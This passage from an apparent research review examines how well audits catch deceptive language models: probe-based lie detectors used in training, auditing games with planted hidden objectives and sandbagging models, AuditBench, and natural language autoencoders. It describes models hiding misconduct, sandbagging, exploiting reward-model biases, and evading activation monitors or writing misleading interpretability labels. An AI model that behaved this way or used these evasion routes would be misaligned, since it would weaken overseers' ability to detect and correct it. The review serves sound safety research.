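KL measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of undetected deception was about 90% at low β, and raising β pushed the deception rate towards zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, training on existing replies, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model. They also found that an SAE-based detector generally did worse than a probe on the full activations.

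The probe always read the original model's activations, even when it scored a trained model's replies, so the trained model could lower its score only by changing its text. The experiment shows that training can produce text that evades an activation probe, but it doesn't test whether training would also change the model's own activations. Many deceptive replies from the GRPO model in the table's second row scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

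Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on larger models. With a probe that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at exploiting the probe's gaps. But if the final test used the same probe and threshold, the probe missed at least 14% of the largest model's lies, and more if some of its replies were honest, compared with 1% of the lies in the training data. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe will be as accurate after training as it was before.

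The probe also needed training data that matched its task. A probe trained on the same dataset and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest replies and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Probes trained on other datasets caught just as many lies but wrongly flagged 3.7–14% of honest replies for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. Training a probe on pre-written text caused a similar problem when the model would later learn from its own replies. In an 8-billion-parameter model, such a probe flagged more than half of truthful replies when set to catch most lies.

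Probes for more realistic deception may fall well short of the recommended 90%. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents that used tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had a high AUROC (0.979) but caught only 56.8% of falsifying transcripts at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. A probe for falsification, concealment and equivocation together caught 35.9% at the 2% rate. In the GRPO experiments, training with probes that caught so few lies produced mostly deceptive models. The comparison is rough because the *AgentDecept* probes used activations from a different model as it processed the agents' transcripts. A probe on the agent itself might do better.

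All these lie-detector training experiments used a somewhat artificial task. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie, so a monitor that read the text would have done better than the probe. They also didn't test models that write out their reasoning, or training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which makes up a growing share of post-training.

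### What a pass is worth after training

The cost to the auditor can be large even if training leaves the model no worse. Take the earlier example again, with a 10% chance of deception before the audit and a 95% pass rate for non-deceptive models. If deceptive models pass 30% of the time, then:

P(deceptive | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

Now suppose training has weakened the signals that the audit looks for, so that deceptive models pass 90% of the time:

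P(deceptive | pass) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive. The original audit would catch 70 of them, and the weakened one only 10. A pass on the weakened audit would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to 9.5%, which hardly justifies running it. The report of a pass would look the same for either audit, since it would list the same latents, all inactive.

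Using the audit to select models does less damage than training on it, provided that the training attempts are independent. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example where only 10% of attempts produce an aligned model, and the test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with a different method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and the test is easy to get around, the chance probably stays near 10%. The post presents this second figure as a guess about how training would behave, whereas the first follows from the assumptions.

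Checkpoints are snapshots of a single training run, so they aren't independent attempts. If the run has made the model deceptive, all of its late checkpoints may be deceptive. Suppose the developer tests five of them and releases any that passes. If all five are deceptive and each independently has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A pass therefore lowers the probability of deception only slightly, from 10% to about 8.5%. An auditor who sees just the released checkpoint, and not the four that failed, would wrongly calculate 3.4%. A commenter on the post makes a related objection, that separate attempts may all fail for the same reason.

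### The dispute over training on internal signals

Supporters of training on internal signals argue that it can improve behaviour that is expensive to check by other means. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for correcting its own false factual claims. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much per rewarded correction as the reference grader, which could search the web. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims, 35 from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't earn a reward just by changing its activations. The result is promising for factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that the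 same method would remove a hidden aim.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could use detectors to study how to prevent misalignment, by repeatedly trying changes or even by training against the detector, and that this would be more useful with more robust detectors. A reader objects in a comment on the post that training against a detector would probably produce misalignment that the detector can no longer find. Repeatedly trying changes has a similar problem, because when the detector stops flagging a model, the developer may not know whether the model improved or the detector stopped working.

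*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the validation post, rejects a simple rule against training on such signals. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, and almost all of them are at least partly related to alignment. The reply argues that some measures are more useful in training, and others are more useful held back to check the result. This seems right, and it explains part of the disagreement, since supporters mostly ask whether training on a signal improves the model, while critics ask whether anyone could still check that it had.

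Suppose, keeping the earlier numbers, that training on the signal makes some deceptive models honest and raises the pass rate of the rest from 30% to 90%. Training would have to make about 64% of the deceptive models honest for a pass to leave the same 3.4% risk as in the original audit. Nearly all of the reassurance would then come from believing that the training had worked, because the pass itself would lower the risk only from about 3.6% to 3.4%.

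## Whether a model could hide its computation on purpose

Training can suppress a warning sign by accident. To hide its computation on purpose, a model would need a motive, some knowledge of how auditors will examine it, and enough control over its own activations to change what they find. It would also have to do this without losing so much ability that the loss exposed it or kept it from achieving its aim.

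Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, expect any misaligned model that poses a catastrophic risk to have hidden goals, know about auditing methods, and be able to reason about evading them. Such a model may still be unable to control its activations, just as a person who knows a brain scan is coming and wants to distort the results may not know how to change their brain activity.

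### Why an explanation leaves room to hide

A model can hide its computation only if two different computations can look the same to an auditor. Mathematical results about two older kinds of explanation show that this can easily happen.

Feature attribution gives each input of a model a number for how much it contributed to the output. ("Feature" here means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income, not a pattern in the activations.) Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its numbers φⱼ add up to the difference between the model's output on the example x and its average output on a set of reference inputs X, the baseline:

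Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, the method gives each input the same number it would give if that input's function were the whole model.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near x and any number, some model behaves that way near x and receives that number as its attribution. Suppose a model f has one input, the example is x = 0 and the baseline is the single point 1. Completeness then requires the attribution φ to equal f(0) − f(1). A model that is flat around 0 can receive 0, 5 or −5, depending only on its output at 1. A model that rises steeply around 0 but has the same output at 1 as at 0 receives 0. An attribution of 0 is therefore consistent with both a model that ignores small changes to its input and one that is very sensitive to them.

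It follows that any test using only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours obeys this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's worst-case rate of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case rate of clearing the model when the behaviour is absent. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and attribution works for them. The gradient, which is the slope of the model at x, isn't a complete method, and it does answer questions about a small enough neighbourhood.

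This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that separately by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together.

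Feature visualisation has a similar problem. It generates an image that activates one unit of an image network as strongly as possible, and researchers take the image as a picture of what the unit detects. Suppose a perfect version supplied the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with their values, 1 and 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image would never be wrong by more than 0.5. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that no use of the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another possible unit with the same two extremes and very different values in between.

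The visualisations can't guarantee that a user will correctly judge even whether a new image's activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. Knowing that the unit is monotonic or convex doesn't change this. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for example that the unit is a straight-line function of a single input.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show unrelated things while barely changing its accuracy. In an unmodified network, they found that through the first two thirds of the layers, activations from photographs of a class differed from those from the class's visualisation about as much as they differed from those from photographs of other classes. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

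Neither theorem covers SAE latents, but a latent's label has the same weakness. The label comes from passages where the latent was active, and many different functions agree on those passages but differ elsewhere. A "concealment" latent could match its label on ten million tokens of web text and still stay off in the one programming session where the model conceals something. Testing it on more web text wouldn't reveal this.

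As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could cover a language model's possible prompts this way.

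The theorems limit what anyone can infer from a summary alone, but a white-box auditor also has the weights and can intervene on the activations. The theorems prove that misleading models exist, not that a model could turn itself into one.

### Motive and knowledge of the audit

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up rule-breaking without being told to, though their activations still showed signs of it. This is some evidence that a model could have a motive to hide its computation.

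A model that helps run the audit might not need to control its activations to hide its computation. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that language models can write latent labels that mislead an overseer and still score about as well as reference labels. A developer may well choose its own latest model to write the labels. The auditor would then trust those labels partly because of their score, even though misleading labels can score well too.

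Models often recognise that they are being tested, and published papers describe the usual auditing methods. A model would find it harder to learn which layer, latents and thresholds an auditor will use. It might not need those details, because McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that a model can learn concealment that also works against monitors that weren't used in its training, with little loss on standard benchmarks. Daniels and colleagues found that strategic deception can lead both black-box and white-box audits to confident wrong answers, so an auditor can't treat a confident result as evidence that the audit wasn't misled.

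### How well models control their activations without training

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, describes experiments on Claude models, up to Opus 4.1, that nobody had trained for concealment. Lindsey told each model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and then measured how closely the activations matched the direction for that word.

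Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it above baseline when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, so an incentive can be enough. In Opus 4.1 the word's representation faded to baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it persisted to the end. The newer model could thus represent the word without it affecting the output. But the difference in representation strength between the two instructions was generally larger in the older, less capable models.

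*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. It combined six measures of control into a score from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, and size didn't predict the score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, scored highest, and newer models tended to score lower than older ones in the same family.

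Nearly all the models could adjust how strongly they represented a concept when asked to think about it at an intensity from 1 to 4. None could confine the change to a layer the researchers named, which would make it harder to fool an auditor who watches several layers. When told not to think about a concept, most could reduce it only to the level it would have had without being mentioned.

Reaching that level was often sufficient to avoid detection. Kowalski and colleagues set probes to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary trials and tested them on nine models. The probes caught nearly all the "think" trials in most models, but only 5–21% of the "don't think" trials. For Gemma 3 27B, a natural language autoencoder mentioned the concept in 32% of "think" trials and in none of 500 "don't think" trials.

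The copying task doesn't measure whether a model can keep using a fact while removing the signs of it, so these results are less bad for auditors than they sound. A model copying a sentence about a crowded bus has no use for the concept of bread, so a probe that doesn't detect the concept may be right. A deceptive model would have to keep using the fact it was hiding, such as that its tests had failed.

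Another kind of experiment adapts neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues tried this with language models in 2025 and reported that the models could control their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that those models could choose what to write. A model that sees high scores for kind sentences can write another kind sentence without access to its own activations.

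Aoki and colleagues therefore made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score rose with the probe reading in some sessions, fell with it in others, and was random in the rest. On a test of sentiment, the readings drifted upwards in all three groups. Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

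Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested ten open models with 9 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 42 different scores. To separate control from drift, they told the model to raise the score in some sessions and to lower it in others, and ran each kind with real and with random feedback. If R is the average score with real feedback and Z the average with random feedback, their measure is:

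control = (R_raise − Z_raise) − (R_lower − Z_lower)

A drift that real feedback causes under both instructions cancels out.

When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points on a scale where most ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them, so it had probably learned which sentences score well. When the sentence was fixed, Qwen3.5-27B showed the most control, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven were within 0.2 points of zero.

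Baldelli and colleagues then tested whether eight models could learn to control the scores of six monitors, including one for deception, on sentences that the monitors flagged. None learned to lower the scores. Qwen3.5-27B showed about one point of control, all of it from raising the score. Letting the models reason before each reply had no lasting effect. Telling them what the monitor detected and suggesting a mental strategy didn't help and, if anything, made the results worse.

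A bigger problem was that the monitors' scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. SAEs can be unstable too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an input can shift an SAE's readings a lot while the model's own activations barely move. With the models tested so far, an auditor has more reason to worry about unreliable measurements than about deliberate control by the model.

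That may not hold for stronger models. Kowalski and colleagues scored two Olmo models at several stages of training. Their control scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed to raise them. The decline across newer models suggests the opposite, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What hiding would cost

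In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that activations can look harmless to both SAE and probe monitors while the unwanted behaviour continues. However, the model made more mistakes on a harder task, writing database queries. McGuinness and colleagues found little loss in performance, but they measured it on standard benchmarks. The loss may depend on how much computation the model has to disguise, which is much less for leaving a failed test out of a report than for planning and carrying out a long sabotage.

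Kowalski and colleagues' results on harder tasks fit this only loosely. They had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The instruction didn't lower its accuracy, even on problems so hard that it solved only 11% of them. Its control over the concept weakened as the problems got harder, and on the hardest ones the effect was no longer clearly above zero. But the model was adding a concept it didn't need for the task, which is probably easier than disguising one it needed.

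Ability tests are unlikely to reveal the drop in performance caused by hiding computation. If a model hid something in one task out of 1,000, and its success rate on such tasks fell by 20 percentage points, its overall success rate would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

### What has happened unprompted

Models have covered up misconduct and recognised tests without being told to. They have also gained some control over their activations through ordinary training, though in the experiments they used it only when they were instructed to or when a reward or score depended on it.

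The more alarming results all depended on help from the researchers. Bailey and colleagues deliberately searched for ways to produce the concealment, and McGuinness and colleagues trained it into their models. Daniels and colleagues elicited deception with a prompt refined using feedback from the audits, and they call the result the first documented case of strategic deception through activations. Lermen and colleagues mostly told their models to deceive. In one scenario they instead gave the model a reason to avoid honest labels, and it showed signs of scheming. That is the closest of these results to unprompted concealment, but it involved labels, not the model's own activations.

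No model in these experiments started hiding its activations without someone training, prompting or pushing it to. The experiments show that concealment is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Why the caught cases say little about the missed ones

An audit that relies on activations mostly catches models that don't hide them, so auditors can't take much comfort from the fact that activations usually exposed the models they have caught.

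Suppose there are 100 deceptive models, and 20 of them hide their activations. The audit catches 90% of those that don't hide and 5% of those that do:

| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Activations not hidden | 72 | 8 |
| Activations hidden | 1 | 19 |

Only 1 of the 73 caught models (1.4%) was hiding its activations, compared with 19 of the 27 missed models (70%). If none of the 100 models had been hiding anything, the audit would have caught 90, all with revealing activations. The auditor sees only the caught models, which would look almost the same in both cases.

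Choosing cases by the model's behavior instead, as Anthropic did with the cover-ups, removes only part of this bias. A model that can disguise its activations would probably also be careful about what it leaves in the transcript.

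## How auditors do on models with planted secrets

Researchers need models with known secrets to find out how many deceptive models an audit misses. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is, and the red team checks whether the blue team's report is correct.

Asking auditors to find a secret planted in a model tests an audit much more directly than a feature metric does, because it covers everything the verdict depends on, including the choice of what to examine and the judgement of the people who read the results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic researchers, presents these auditing games as a response to a question about any finished audit: "Did our audit catch everything?"

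### A model that played to its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (March 2025), describes a game with four blue teams. The red team took Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and trained it further on invented documents about reward models, which imitate human ratings to score another model's replies during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to replies that tell users to see a doctor.

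The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five too, along with new ones described in a prompt. It had therefore learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The red team also trained it to keep this aim secret.

The blue teams had about three days. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. The last column shows the total hours of work before each team made the key discovery:

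| Team | Access | Found the aim | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

All three winning teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 documents in the pretraining data they received. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one for reward-model biases, and the passages that activated it most were the invented documents. Team 2 reached a similar latent by a longer route. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies as if the model were planning in secret, and noticed that some continuations mentioned reward models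 and an Oxford study. Those words would have led straight to the documents, but the team happened to find them slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name.

Team 1's time makes auditing with SAEs look faster than it was. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs. They split it after one researcher found the answer before most of the others were awake, so Team 1's time is that of the fastest member of a larger group.

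The SAE may not have been necessary either. Marks and colleagues later used team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search used only a small separate model, so it couldn't have revealed anything hidden in the audited one. The SAE might have worked in much the same way, by matching one text about AI behaviour with another.

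SAEs did better than the search on other inputs. When the query was a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, the search usually failed, but the SAE still led to latents for reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary questions. Of about a million latents, only 83 were active on more than 90% of these markers, few enough for an auditor to read easily, and two were about reward-model biases. But Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they thought of checking the marker only after they had seen a relevant latent there. They concluded that interpretability can in principle help an audit, but that more blind games are needed to show whether it does in practice.

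Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data. It noticed many odd behaviours but identified less than 15% of those that came from the hidden aim. It also couldn't rule out that developers had trained each oddity into the model directly, a question the training data would often have settled. The lack of weights probably mattered less, because team 3 had them and never used them. Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic, so differences in experience may also have affected the result. The game is good evidence that access to training data helps, but weak evidence about SAEs.

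Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open replication of the model and reported that methods from the game informed audits of production models.

### When some of the models are innocent

The game had only one model, which had a planted secret, so it couldn't test whether auditors would wrongly flag a model without one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by underperforming on tests of it, and three did not. The team also gave some of the five harmless odd habits.

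The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. After each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on a cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
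| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a model that the audit should have caught. Yew, which the team thought almost certainly guilty, was in effect a copy of the trusted model that it had for comparison. The rules gave the team a reason to state extreme probabilities, so it was probably less sure than the table suggests. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

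The blue team had good evidence against Cedar but gave it little weight because the team couldn't be confident that its probes were measuring deception. It had trained the probes to tell apart a model's activations when playing an honest character and when playing a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests and at both layers the team examined, and no other model scored so consistently high.

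Properly validating a probe requires examples of the audited model known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, which nobody has for a model they don't trust. The blue team instead told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team discarded its probe, and later analysis confirmed that the probe didn't detect Oak's sandbagging. Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because underperforming on request may look different inside a model from underperforming out of a trained habit.

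The team also needed a baseline to judge whether a score was high. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set after the game. If a model is also deceptive in the baseline conversations, its test scores will look normal. If the auditor instead picks conversations where deception is implausible, those conversations may be too different from the tests to give a useful comparison. The harmless habits also set off the probes in two models, and the team had no clean way to correct for that.

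The rules made the probes' task easier in one respect, because the red team couldn't train its models against white-box detectors.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They found some suspicious latents in both sandbagging models, including one labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, this latent was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the most active latents and correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging. They also checked the ordinary model that the red team had made Cedar and Oak from. Its most active latent on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken that as evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have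 helped.

Training gave the best results. When the blue team trained Cedar on one correct solution to a test, its performance rose sharply, which exposed its sandbagging. But the same training raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak sandbagged, but Taylor and colleagues did so later, and Oak improved by about 35 points.

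### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Luck matters a lot in an auditing game with only one or five models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*, so they could repeat each audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. These included flattering users, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to programming problems.

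They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then gave each model weaker or stronger training against confessing, which made four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

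With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write varied inputs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having the audited model continue many different openings as plain text outside the chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its secret. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

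White-box tools helped less. On models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by almost 4 points. Steering the model towards honesty worked worst, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit.

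SAEs gave little benefit on average for any of the four kinds of model, but they helped a lot with one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them. The SAE showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did even better on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

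The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger protection. On the second group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

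At these rates, a clean result might provide little reassurance. In the earlier example, the prior chance of deception was 10% and innocent models passed 95% of the time. If each unsuccessful run counts as a pass, passing would lower the chance of deception to 5.4% for the easiest group and 8.3% for the hardest. Even these figures overstate the reassurance, because the agent knew that every model had a secret and could make ten guesses. AuditBench has no innocent models, so it can't show how often the agent would accuse one.

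### Evidence that auditors had but didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues often saw an agent fail even though a tool had found good evidence. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three main reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool to make the model continue plain text, the agent never used it. When a second model did this work automatically, the success rate rose sharply.

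A tool could also distract the agent from a better approach. In one set-up, the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that mostly checks for dramatic misconduct. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

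The third reason was that agents failed to interpret the evidence. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the solutions were real.

Human auditors have had the same problem. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, team 3 sampled text from the model with an empty prompt and got a few long passages that mentioned reward-model biases, but nobody noticed. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had probe results that pointed to Cedar and cleared it anyway. A clean audit can therefore mean that the auditors had the evidence but missed it or didn't believe it. Better auditors might fix this, though better dictionaries would not, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of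 late 2026.

### Natural language autoencoders

One way to narrow the gap is to make a tool's output easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs a verbalizer, like the one in the Mythos Preview audit, with a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the audited model. The verbalizer V writes a few short paragraphs about an activation h. The reconstructor R receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

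L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both parts are first trained on Claude's summaries of text passages, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. A penalty for moving the verbalizer too far from its starting point also helps keep its text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations.

The loss has no term for truth, so a false sentence lowers it as much as a true one if both help the reconstructor equally. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on wording that is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the two parts had developed a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

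Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the four-team game, with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Earlier agents had won this game with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on data that didn't, so they trained both their NLA and their SAE on general text without the documents. When the agent had no access to the model's training data, it found the hidden aim in 12–15% of runs with an NLA, according to Anthropic, and in under 3% without one, even if it had other interpretability tools.

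In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and read in the NLA's output that the chocolate was an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it showed the behavior but not its cause. SAEs didn't reliably help the agent in any condition.

The result is impressive because the agent identified the aim from the model's activations, without finding the documents that had taught the model that aim. But a single run would miss the aim at least 85% of the time. At a 12% success rate, ten runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time. An auditor would then have to recognise the one or two correct reports among the ten.

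The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA near the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA two thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the idea behind them. Anthropic placed its SAE for Mythos Preview at about the later position, though the best layer may be different in that model.

NLAs often make things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description also hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though only on average. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims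 about the model's reasoning, which matter most.

NLAs also miss things. In a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA detected this suspicion in fewer transcripts than a reader of the text would have, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to only 50 tokens per transcript. They sampled tokens because an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many programming sessions are longer than that.

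Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on a small open model and tracked several auditing abilities during training, all of which improved at first. Later, the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when the author of a book had lived, while reconstruction kept improving. As a quality score, reconstruction therefore has the same weakness for NLAs as for SAEs. Bazzani and Mossing think further training may replace details useful to an auditor with others more useful for rebuilding the activation.

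They also reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate and the NLA less sensitive to concepts they injected into the activations. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

All these games used planted behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviour that models showed without special training. An AI agent looked for surprising replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused those replies.

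In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program. The function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. The agent could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

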